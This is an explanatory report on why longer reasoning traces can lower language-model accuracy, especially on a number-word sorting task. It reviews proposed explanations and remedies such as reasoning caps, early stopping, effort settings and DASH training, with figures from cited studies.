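Models learn from text in which some words and problems are nearly always followed by the same thing. "One, two, three" is far more common than "one, three, two", and a story about breeding rabbits usually leads to the Fibonacci sequence. A reasoning trace can strengthen such an association. Once the trace mentions that "two" means 2, the model is more likely to continue with a sentence about numerical order.

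If this explanation is right, wrong answers should match the familiar meaning or the well-known solution, and they should become less common when the wording no longer resembles the familiar case. Malek and colleagues found both patterns with their altered puzzles, and Jang and colleagues' results on ReasoningTrap also support the explanation.

But models without long reasoning traces also gave the familiar wrong answers to the altered riddles and puzzles, so these errors don't depend on long reasoning. Familiarity can therefore explain which wrong answer a model gives, but not why more thinking would make that answer more likely. Reasoning could also make it less likely, by letting the model check whether the familiar solution fits.

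### More steps, more chances to change the answer

Each further step of reasoning might correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. A simple model shows what follows from that. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that at every step a right answer has a 2 per cent chance of becoming wrong, and a wrong answer has an 8 per cent chance of becoming right. Then:

accuracy after the next step = 0.98 × accuracy now + 0.08 × (1 − accuracy now)

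Accuracy stops changing at 80 per cent. At that point, 2 per cent of the 80 right answers in every hundred go wrong, which is 1.6, and 8 per cent of the 20 wrong ones come right, which is also 1.6. After t steps:

accuracy = 0.80 + 0.9ᵗ × (starting accuracy − 0.80)

| Steps | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 98 | 26 |
| 5 | 92 | 45 |
| 10 | 87 | 59 |
| 20 | 82 | 73 |
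| 50 | 80 | 80 |

The same process lowers accuracy on the easy set by 13 points in ten steps and raises it on the hard set by 39. Accuracy on the easy questions falls because it starts above the level at which gains and losses balance, not because the model reasons any worse on them. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for models that users repeatedly ask to correct their answers, although each round there is a separate prompt, not a step within one trace.

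The illustration assumes that every question has the same two probabilities, which is unlikely. A question is easy partly because the model rarely loses the right answer to it. If the chance of losing the right answer on the easy set were 0.2 per cent instead of 2, accuracy would level off at about 98 per cent. Zhou, Rong and Lin's experiment supports this criticism, since a small number of problems accounted for much of the loss.

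The chance of recovering from a mistake matters just as much. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata measured it in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026). They collected correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each trace at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, tampered with it, and had the model continue eight times from each version. They added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of a trace on another topic.

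A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations ended correctly. By that standard, the models nearly always recovered. Recovery was weakest in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and after changes near the start of a trace. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99 per cent accuracy after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". About 15 per cent of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt. The share jumped after an inserted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, the share fell to about 7 per cent, and final accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. So the rechecking that makes traces long also helps models correct themselves.

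These findings suggest that the illustration's 8 per cent chance of recovery is far too low for problems a model can solve, though they don't rule out harm from extra steps. If the chance of recovery were 50 per cent, with the same 2 per cent chance of a loss, accuracy would settle at 96 per cent instead of 80. Even so, 50 per cent would be too high in some cases. The robustness score allows three failures in eight, and an inserted mistake may be easier for the model to detect than one it has just made in its own reasoning.

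Models may also be worse at catching mistakes in sorting than in other tasks. In a separate test, von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first error in a worked solution. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was also tested in SortBench, found it 86.8 per cent of the time in tracking shuffled objects and 78.3 per cent in arithmetic, but only 29.2 per cent in sorting words. Word sorting was also o3's weakest task, at 64.3 per cent.

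### A first impression that conflicts with the reasoning

A model that has already counted three *r*s in "strawberry" may count them again several times. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the question itself produces a quick guess, which they call an internal bias, before the model starts reasoning. The model may never write the guess down, but if its reasoning then leads to a different answer, the conflict makes it more likely to recheck.

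To reveal the model's quick guess, Dang and colleagues closed its reasoning section before it had written anything there and made it answer, 64 times per question. On letter-counting questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99.2 per cent of the time after reasoning, but its most common quick guess was right only 55.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then split the questions by how far the quick guesses were from the reasoned answer. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 736 tokens in the half with the larger gap and 557 in the other half. Across three models and three sets of questions, traces were 21 to 43 per cent longer when the gap was larger.

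Difficult questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces. But the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether the gap was large or small, so most of the difference came from what they wrote afterwards. Dang and colleagues also intervened directly. When a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 first reached an answer in its trace, they deleted the question from the prompt and let the model continue from its own reasoning. They measured the effect as:

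cut in redundant reasoning = (length with the question − length without it) ÷ (length with the question − length up to the first answer)

On English letter counting, the deletion cut the average output from 541 tokens to 453. The model reached its first answer after 259 tokens, so the deletion removed 88 of the 282 tokens that followed, or 31 per cent.

| Task | Cut in redundant reasoning (%) | Accuracy with the question (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
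|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 31.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 35.8 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| KnowLogic (logic questions) | 33.1 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. The two AIME gains were one and three problems out of 30. Dang and colleagues attribute the gains largely to traces that had been stuck repeating the same text but now reached an answer.

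Deleting the question removes both the source of a first impression and what the model would check its answer against, so it could shorten rechecking whatever the reason for it. In a more specific second experiment, Dang and colleagues chose 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's quick guesses were close to its reasoned answers, and trained it on 50 rewordings of a wrong answer to each. Its traces were then 455 tokens long, compared with 356 for a model trained on wrong answers to other questions, and its accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 89.5. Training on correct answers to the 500 questions with the worst guesses shortened traces from 601 tokens to 412 and raised accuracy from 67.0 to 76.6 per cent.

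This is good evidence that a wrong first impression lengthens reasoning. The evidence that it lowers accuracy is less clear, because the model had learned a false answer and might have just repeated it. On letter counting, DeepSeek-R1 had a wrong first impression nearly half the time but still scored 99.2 per cent, which shows that a model can almost always overcome one.

Distance from the instruction is an explanation of lower accuracy, whereas the deletion experiment mainly measured length. The experiment also seems to contradict that explanation, because deleting the question should have made answers much worse if losing sight of it does harm. But by the time the model reached its first answer, it had usually copied what it needed into the trace, and the tasks asked only for a number or a choice of options. The explanation applies especially to instructions that the model must follow while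 writing its final answer, such as a ban on commas. Deleting that ban would probably lead to more commas, even if it also shortened the trace.

The two explanations disagree about what attention to the question does. In the letter-counting traces, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to recheck. Dang and colleagues suggest that this rise revives the model's first impression, and that the model comes to rely on its reasoning as attention to the question fades. Under the distance explanation, the same fading causes the model to lose track of the instruction. Both could be right if the model no longer needs the question to keep its answer correct but still needs it to put the answer in the right form.

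### Training that puts little or no price on length

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers regardless of how long its reasoning was, so the reward did not directly train the model to stop. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which a model's internal activity indicated that its answer was correct, but the model did not reliably use this signal and kept checking. If training is responsible, the waste should be greatest on easy questions, where extra text rarely reduces the reward.

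Rewarding only correct answers could still discourage length indirectly, if long traces are wrong more often. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that this is what happens, because accuracy first rises and then falls as a trace gets longer. Adding 25 numbers takes 24 additions. A model can do them one at a time in 24 steps, or about five at a time in five steps. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them, and every one has to be right. In the simplest version of the theory:

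accuracy = α × [(1 − T ÷ C) × (1 − T ÷ (N × M))]ᴺ

Here T is the number of operations in the task, N is the number of steps, M is the number of operations the model can handle in one step, and α and C are constants. The first bracket is the chance of setting up the next step correctly, and the second is the chance of solving it. Raising N makes each step easier to solve but creates more chances for error. Accuracy therefore follows an inverted U as N increases, and the best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more able models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory and also concludes that a best length exists and that it is shorter for more able models.

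Wu and colleagues tested this on a very small model trained to add numbers. On problems with 24 additions, its accuracy was:

| Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96 |
| 6 | 95 |
| 8 | 94 |
| 12 | 89 |
| 24 | 68 |

If the errors were independent, these figures would mean that each step was right 99.2 per cent of the time in the five-step solutions but only 98.4 per cent in the 24-step ones, even though each step in the longer solutions involved just one addition. The extra errors probably came from rewriting the remaining numbers at every step. DeepSeek-r1 similarly lost items in SortBench when it wrote out a list repeatedly.

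Wu and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers. It began with an equal mix of solution lengths and gradually shifted toward five-step solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems also wrote shorter responses as its accuracy improved. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), several reinforcement learning algorithms led to a similar final length for a given model and task. These results suggest that rewarding correct answers does not always make traces longer, as it did for R1-Zero.

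The theory explains less about a model that already has the right answer, because it treats rechecking as another way of dividing up a task and so assumes that the later steps are needed. The indirect pressure to be brief also disappears when length does not affect accuracy, which seems to be the case for easy questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) grouped questions by how often a model solved them and compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. Accuracy on the easy questions was high at almost every length, with a slight drop for the longest responses. Length mattered mainly for questions that the model could solve only some of the time. Training on correct answers could therefore teach a model a sensible length for those questions and still leave it with long traces on easy ones.

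Developers also train models on worked examples, which may teach them to think at the wrong times. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (May 2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues studied models trained on two kinds of worked example. Those from DeepSeek-V3 went straight to the answer, while those from DeepSeek-R1 often included backtracking and checking. Nothing in the examples explained why some problems called for checking and others didn't.

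The models seem to have learned to tie the length of their thinking to irrelevant cues, such as the first word of a trace. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be long and full of checking, while those that began with "To" tended to be short and direct. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the first word themselves, the length and accuracy of the response often changed substantially. By default, the models thought for too long about questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and did better when forced to start with "To". On sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7, they usually went straight to an answer, and making them start with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60 per cent.

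This fits the idea that training examples taught the models poor habits about length. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't retrain the DeepSeek models on a different mix of examples, so they haven't shown that the mix was the cause. They did run such a test on a related choice, whether to solve school mathematics problems in words or in code. The model's choice on each new problem became increasingly one-sided when each training problem came with only one kind of solution, and stayed more balanced when each came with both. The paper's main subject is the loss of variety in a model's answers, and most of its controlled experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

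Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, also blame training data that follows no rule about length. They propose two laws for how an ideal model would behave:

thinking length ≈ a × difficulty

accuracy = exp(−b × difficulty)

Difficulty is the smallest number of basic steps in a valid solution, and a and b depend on the model. The second law follows if every step has the same chance of success, independent of the other steps. Since nobody can calculate the difficulty of most questions exactly, Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences of the first law. Thinking should get longer as a question gets harder, and a prompt that combines two unrelated questions should take about as much thinking as the two questions take in total when asked separately.

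The ten models tested mostly met the first condition. On 40 questions, each with 30 versions that needed progressively more steps, the rank correlation between the number of steps and the length of thinking ranged from 0.88 to 0.995. None met the second condition. On 250 pairs of mathematics problems, the length of thinking for the combined prompt differed from the expected total by 32 to 53 per cent on average. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it.

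A model can have these high correlations and still overthink severely. If it wrote 1,000 tokens for a one-step question and 1,030 for a 30-step one, its rank correlation could be perfect, because rank correlation measures only whether length rises with the number of steps, not by how much. A training experiment is better evidence that examples affect how a model allocates its thinking. Zhang and colleagues trained four models on correct traces, chosen so that the length for a combined question matched the sum of the lengths for its separate questions. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 points for correct traces chosen at random. This shows that the choice of examples matters, but it does not show that a lack of rules about length caused the original errors.

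### Confusion that makes traces long

Long traces could also be associated with wrong answers because a model writes more when it is already failing to solve the problem. In that case, stopping it sooner would save tokens without correcting the answer.

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for correct ones, depending on the benchmark, although their lengths overlapped a lot. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) attributes the same pattern to the difficulty of the questions.

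Longer thinking also goes with lower accuracy among answers to the same question, so differences between questions can't be the whole explanation. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared the shortest and longest of several answers with one picked at random. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. Across all the benchmarks, choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. This could easily happen if confusion during an attempt makes a model both think longer and answer wrongly.

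Long traces are a sign of confusion in only some models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3 per cent in the groups with fairly short traces and fell to 44.4 per cent in the group with the longest. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it fell from 91.1 to 24.4 per cent. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy hardly changed with length. Their traces were generally long, and the longest ones contained more checking and rewording but not more mistakes.

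Confusion can't explain the harm in experiments where researchers set the length of thinking, such as Fu and colleagues' forced continuations and the larger budgets that made Claude Opus 4 worse at counting fruit. It probably explains much of what Gema and colleagues saw on logic puzzles, where longer responses were less accurate when the models chose the length, but larger budgets sometimes helped. In general, confusion may account for most of the correlation between length and error, and real harm from longer thinking for a smaller part.

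A model may also write a long trace because a question is hard for it, and then do worse because its failed attempts influence what it tries next. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, among traces for the same question, shorter ones and those with less reviewing were more accurate. The researchers suspected that abandoned attempts were the problem. When they deleted these attempts from the traces before letting the model continue, accuracy rose substantially.

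The models' recovery from inserted errors doesn't necessarily contradict this. Von Recum and colleagues mostly altered a single step in an otherwise correct trace, on problems the model had already solved. After a long failed attempt of its own, a model has much more misleading text to work from, and it may not be able to solve the problem reliably.

### Which explanations account for value order

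Most of these explanations would fit any mistake, and only some explain why a model makes the specific mistake of sorting number words by value.

| Explanation | Mainly explains | Why value order? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the instruction | lower accuracy | doesn't say |
| A familiar meaning or method | lower accuracy | number words are usually in counting order |
| More steps | lower accuracy | doesn't say |
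| A conflicting first impression | longer traces, perhaps lower accuracy | only if the first guess is counting order |
| Training with little price on length | longer traces | doesn't say |
| Confusion | the link between length and errors | doesn't say |

Random changes of answer are the least likely explanation. Ten different words can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a model that moved them around at random would almost never arrive at counting order. The most obvious explanation is that the familiar meaning of the words favours that order. Experiments by Marjieh and colleagues, in which numbers marked as strings still behaved largely like quantities, make this more plausible.

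Distance explains how a model might lose the instruction, and the familiar meaning of number words helps explain why it then makes this particular error. A model that loses the rule about Python strings and is left with a request to sort a list will still put ordinary English words in alphabetical order, because that is the usual way to sort them. For number words, the usual way is counting order. The model could therefore lose the instruction equally often on both kinds of list, but the error would appear only with number words.

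o3-mini's results give some support to this combination. It converted number words to integers only in lists of 128 or 256 items, where the instruction was furthest from the end of the answer and the model had the most to write. A first impression ought to affect short lists too. But long lists differ in other ways, and converting the words may simply have made so many comparisons easier. Distance is less convincing for DeepSeek-r1, which had sometimes restated the rule in its trace.

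Dang and colleagues' method could show whether a model tends towards counting order before it reasons. Researchers would have one reasoning model repeatedly sort short lists of number words immediately, then compare the results with its answers after reasoning. If the immediate answers were mostly in counting order, the words' familiar meaning would be influencing the model before it reasoned, and reasoning would be correcting some of the errors. If the immediate answers were mostly alphabetical and the reasoned ones were not, the error would be arising during reasoning. SortBench's results for models without reasoning traces slightly favour the second possibility, but those were different models.

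## Ways to reduce the harm and what they cost

Most remedies make a model reason less, either on every question or only on those where reasoning seems unlikely to help. Others change what the model reads just before it answers, or how developers train it, without changing how much it reasons. For sorting, a model can also use a program. Almost every remedy researchers have measured lowers accuracy on some other task.

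### Shorter budgets

Jang and colleagues applied the same caps to Qwen3-32B's reasoning on ReasoningTrap's altered mathematics problems and on the original problems. When a trace reached the cap, they inserted a sentence saying that the user's time was limited and the model had to answer now, then closed the reasoning section.

| Cap on reasoning | Altered AIME (%) | Original AIME (%) | Altered MATH-500 (%) | Original MATH-500 (%) |
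|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Low (2,000 tokens) | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium (6,000 for AIME, 4,000 for MATH-500) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| High (10,000 for AIME, 6,000 for MATH-500) | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |

The low cap raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems by 22 points but lowered it on the originals by 44. Many of the original problems take far more than 2,000 tokens to solve, so the model often had to answer before it had finished reasoning.

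Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on the mix of questions. If p is the share of altered problems, a cap breaks even when:

p × gain on altered problems = (1 − p) × loss on original problems

For the low cap on AIME, p is 67 per cent. Across both sets and all three caps, it ranges from 57 to 71 per cent. A cap would therefore do more good than harm only for someone whose questions were mostly traps, which is true of few users. These estimates are rough because both sets of altered problems are small.

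Telling the model that the problem contained no typos had less of a downside, because the best wording helped on the altered problems without lowering accuracy on the originals.

### Stopping when the answer stays the same

Caldarella and colleagues tested a stopping rule that, unlike a fixed cap, partly depends on the content of the trace. After each reasoning step, they extracted the model's current answer and stopped the trace once that answer had stayed the same for K steps in a row. A small K stops the trace sooner, and an infinite K never stops it early.

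The rule detects whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. If a model sorted "two", "one" and "three" alphabetically, as asked, and repeated the list for several steps, the rule would stop it before it started reasoning about the numerical values. The rule would also stop a model that started with counting order and repeated it for just as long, before it could correct its mistake.

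Caldarella and colleagues applied the early-stopping rule to their five image models. Without it, average accuracy was 66.5 per cent and the average trace had 17.2 steps. With K = 5, accuracy fell to 64.3 per cent and the trace to 8.9 steps. With K = 2, accuracy fell to 63.2 per cent and the trace to 5.1 steps. The rule removed between about half and 70 per cent of the reasoning steps for a loss of two to three points. Accuracy fell because the later steps corrected more answers than they spoiled. The step counts leave out the extra work of extracting an answer after every step.

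They also report that early stopping raised the harmful overthinking rate, the share of questions on which the model is right at some point but wrong at the end. That finding doesn't fit their definition, under which accuracy and the harmful rate add up to the share of questions with at least one correct prefix. A stopped trace is the beginning of the full trace, so it can't contain a correct prefix that the full trace lacks. Stopping early therefore can't raise this sum, but the sum rises in the published results.

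| Stopping rule | Accuracy (%) | Harmful rate (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 10.1 | 76.6 |
| K = 5 | 64.3 | 18.4 | 82.7 |
| K = 2 | 63.2 | 14.1 | 77.3 |

On the same traces, the harmful rate could be at most 12.3 per cent with K = 5 and 13.4 per cent with K = 2. Randomness in the extracted answers might explain the small excess above these limits at K = 2, but not the six-point excess at K = 5. Caldarella and colleagues may have generated new traces for the test or calculated the rate differently for stopped traces. Either way, the figures don't support their conclusion that early stopping makes harmful overthinking more common. Their finding that accuracy fell still holds, because it doesn't depend on the harmful rate.

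### The best that stopping could achieve

A stopping rule might perform poorly because the rule is bad or because there is little to gain. To find out which, Guan and colleagues calculated in October 2026 how well three strategies would do if they always made the best choice. Dynamic routing selects either full reasoning or none before the model starts. A fixed budget sets a token limit that may differ between questions. Dynamic early exit determines when to stop each trace while the model is reasoning.

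Suppose a model attempts the same question twice. In the first trace it reaches the right answer after 500 tokens but later loses it, and in the second it finds the answer only after 3,000. Routing has to treat both traces alike, so it can keep the right answer in the first only by giving it up in the second, and a 500-token limit has the same problem. Early exit can stop the first trace at 500 tokens and let the second continue. In Guan and colleagues' data, the share of reasoning that came after the best point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces for the same question.

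They had already sampled 16 answers after every step of about 92,000 traces, so they knew the accuracy and token cost of stopping at each point. For each strategy and each average token budget, they then found the set of choices with the highest accuracy:

| Strategy | Tokens needed to match full reasoning (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Tokens allowed at highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 71.4 | about 73 | 94.2 |
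| Fixed budget per question | 35.0 | about 76 | 87.2 |
| Dynamic early exit | 14.2 | about 81 | 58.6 |

The token figures are percentages of the tokens used by full reasoning, which scored 72.3 per cent. The ranking of the strategies was inevitable, because a limit of zero or a very high limit reproduces routing, and early exit can reproduce any limit, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. Perfect routing would raise accuracy by less than a percentage point, so skipping reasoning altogether was seldom better on these benchmarks, but routing would still save more than a quarter of the tokens. The benchmarks consist of mathematics, science and programming problems, however, and skipping reasoning may be a better choice on simple tasks.

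The 81 per cent for early exit is the accuracy of full reasoning plus the nine percentage points that Guan and colleagues found the models lost, on average, after the best point in each trace. It therefore isn't new evidence of how much harm overthinking does, and it shares that estimate's upward bias. The 14.2 per cent looks too good for the same reason.

No real method can make these choices, because they depend on knowing which answers are right. Guan and colleagues adapted one published method of each kind and tested it on questions that they had kept out of its training and tuning:

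- ThinkSwitcher predicts a model's accuracy on a question with and without reasoning, and turns reasoning on if the predicted gain is large enough.
- Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens a question needs.
- ThinkBrake, Song and colleagues' method, compares the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning with that of the likeliest other token, and stops when the two are close enough.

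All three fell short of the best possible results for their strategy. The comparison also makes them look slightly better than they are, because it counts only reasoning tokens and not the compute used to make the predictions.

### Choosing when to reason

Li and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the harm that reasoning did to instruction following. In self-selection, the model reads the instruction and decides whether to reason. In the classifier method, a second model makes that decision. In self-review, the model reasons and answers, then is asked to check its response and revise it if necessary. The table gives the percentage of constraints met on IFEval.

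| Model | No reasoning | Always reasoning | Self-selection | Classifier | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 68.8 | 74.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 92.1 |

Li and colleagues measured each gain against always reasoning, and by that standard the classifier improved almost every model. But on IFEval, never asking the model to reason beat the classifier for ten of the 13 models in their results. This comparison is slightly uneven because they trained the classifier on half of the prompts and tested it only on the other half. They also seem to have counted some reasoning traces as part of the answer, so turning reasoning off would raise scores even if the final answers were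 no better.

Self-selection did little on IFEval because the models chose to reason too often. Both Llama models in the table scored exactly the same with self-selection as when they always reasoned, so they probably chose to reason on nearly every prompt. The method worked better on ComplexBench, where it raised every model's score, but mostly only back to the level the model reached without reasoning.

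Self-review was the only one of these methods that often beat answering without reasoning on IFEval, doing so for seven of the 13 models. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than ten points. The smallest models got worse, perhaps because they evaluated their own responses poorly. Most models also did worse with self-review on ComplexBench. Reviewing a good response can make it worse, and the model has to process every request twice.

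Li and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each model, using prompts the model had answered both with and without reasoning. The classifiers were right 75 to 92 per cent of the time about whether reasoning would help. A developer would probably have to train a new one after each model release.

Putting three or four corrected examples in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on IFEval from 79.5 to 87.4 per cent but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 77.3 to 44.5 per cent.

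Some developers train the model itself to decide whether a question needs reasoning. DualMind-VLM, one of the image models in Caldarella and colleagues' study, was trained this way. Its reasoning averaged 11.2 steps, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 66.3 and 66.6 per cent, and DualMind-VLM had the lower harmful rate (8.6 per cent against 11.1). They are different models, so the training may not be the only reason for these results.

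### Effort settings in current products

Commercial models now make a similar choice for themselves. According to Anthropic, Claude decides on each request whether to think, and the effort setting changes how readily and how deeply it thinks. At low effort, it skips thinking on simple tasks where speed matters most. At medium effort, the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it may skip thinking on simple queries. Most other Claude models default to high effort, where they think on most requests that would benefit from it.

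In its help page for Claude app users, Anthropic recommends low and medium effort for routine tasks. For developers, Anthropic treats effort as the main control and suggests adding instructions about thinking to the prompt only if the chosen level doesn't give the right behaviour.

OpenAI's reasoning settings differ by model. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium effort and, according to OpenAI, does not accept "none" or "minimal". The faster GPT-6.1 Terra accepts "none", although OpenAI advises developers to start at medium. A developer using Sol who wants to turn reasoning off for a sorting job may therefore have to switch models.

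OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the effort setting mainly as a trade-off. OpenAI says that lower effort favours speed and uses fewer tokens, while higher effort gives better responses. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a choice between thoroughness and token efficiency. This description fits hard tasks, on which most 2026 models did better at higher effort. For simple tasks, low effort clearly saves money, but the evidence that it can improve accuracy comes mostly from older models such as Claude Opus 4. A user who lowers effort in Anthropic's programming tool may also lose some useful checks.

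### Repeating the instruction after the reasoning

If a model loses track of an instruction during a long trace, repeating the instruction at the end might help. Fu and colleagues tested this on MathIF, their set of 420 mathematics problems with added rules about the form of the answer. When the model was about to finish reasoning, they inserted "Wait" followed by the original constraint, then let it answer.

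With the reminder, Qwen3-32B met every constraint in 59.3 per cent of its responses, up from 43.8 per cent, but its mathematical accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent. That amounts to 65 more responses that met every constraint and 26 fewer correct answers.

The trade-off was worse for the smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 followed all the rules in about 19 more responses but got 39 fewer answers right. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9 to 30.0 per cent, while the average share of rules it followed rose by less than one percentage point.

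Fu and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, but the inserted "Wait" could have caused some of the drop in correct answers. Inserting "Wait" without the constraint would show how much of the drop it causes. The results also report correctness and compliance separately, so it is unclear whether more responses achieved both, which is what a user would want.

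The loss of mathematical accuracy may not matter much for a simple task. Writing a poem without commas, for example, involves no calculation. However, this method requires editing the trace, so in general only people running open-weight models can use it. Users of other models can send the reminder as a second message, but that is closer to self-review.

### Training on the point where the answer goes wrong

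Ordinary reinforcement learning is an imprecise way to reduce harmful overthinking. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, gives each attempt a single score and applies it to every token. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, the whole attempt gets a low score, so training discourages the correct steps along with the later mistakes.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, July 2026) presents DASH, a method that divides the credit more finely. DASH searches each trace for places where the model commits to an answer, such as "the answer is 12", and compares each answer with the known solution. These answers divide the trace into segments, and each segment gets credit according to the answer it leads to.

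Take an invented trace of 500 tokens in which the model gives a wrong answer at token 100, the right one at 200, the right one again at 300, and a wrong one at the end. DASH treats it like this:

1. The first 100 tokens come before any answer. Because the model later found the solution, they get a small positive credit, a tenth of the normal amount.
2. Tokens 101 to 200 lead from a wrong answer to the right one and get full positive credit.
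3. Tokens 201 to 300 only confirm the answer, so they get less. Each further confirmation in a row would get less again, down to a minimum.
4. Tokens 301 to 500 lead away from the right answer and get negative credit. The penalty grows along the segment until it reaches three times its starting size.

The trace as a whole also earns more than one that never reached the solution:

reward = reward for a wrong trace + δ × (1 − tokens after the drift ÷ all tokens)

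Here δ is a fixed bonus for partial success. If 200 of the 500 tokens come after the last right answer, the trace earns 60 per cent of the bonus. More tokens after that answer would reduce the share. Scoring requires only the known solution, so no person or second model has to judge the individual steps.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 16,500 mathematics problems. They combined DASH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a response-length bias. In the Dr. GRPO version, they turned off the growing penalty in step 4. They also tested a simple bonus for short correct answers.

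| Training | OlympiadBench (%) | Minerva (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO and brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| GRPO and DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO and DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

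DASH raised average accuracy only slightly, by 0.5 points with GRPO and 1.3 with Dr. GRPO. The gains also didn't follow the pattern Lee and colleagues expected, in which DASH would help most where the model most often abandoned right answers. They report that this happened most on AIME 2025, but adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy on that exam by 2.8 points. They conclude that DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, although Dr. GRPO alone scored highest.

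The gain over GRPO was larger in two other models, at 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and 4.1 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The partial reward seems to matter most, because when Lee and colleagues removed it from the GRPO version, the Nvidia model's average fell to 54.6 per cent, below where it had started.

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO left the length of responses virtually unchanged, but the model announced a change of approach 41 per cent less often. Any benefit therefore comes from better use of the reasoning and not from savings in tokens. After training with DASH, the Nvidia model scored 1.7 points lower than before on MATH-500, which has easier problems. This matters for simple tasks, where a model already gets more answers right and so more could become wrong. Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics, but the same approach could work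 for sorting, because a program can check every list that a model writes in its trace.

### Sorting with code

A model that can run code doesn't need to compare the words itself. In Python, `sorted(["two", "one", "three"])` returns `['one', 'three', 'two']`, and `sorted` applies the same rule to 256 items as to three. If the list is already in a file or variable, the model doesn't have to copy it and so can't drop an item, as o3-mini and DeepSeek-r1 did in SortBench.

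Running code prevents mistakes in applying a sorting rule, but the model can still choose the wrong rule. If it first turns the words into integers, it will run `sorted([2, 1, 3])` and get `[1, 2, 3]`. If it keeps the words but sorts them by numeric value, it will get `['one', 'two', 'three']`. Both programs run without an error message, and their output may look more trustworthy than a list the model sorted without code. To get the right answer, the model has to pass the strings to `sorted()` unchanged and without a sort key.

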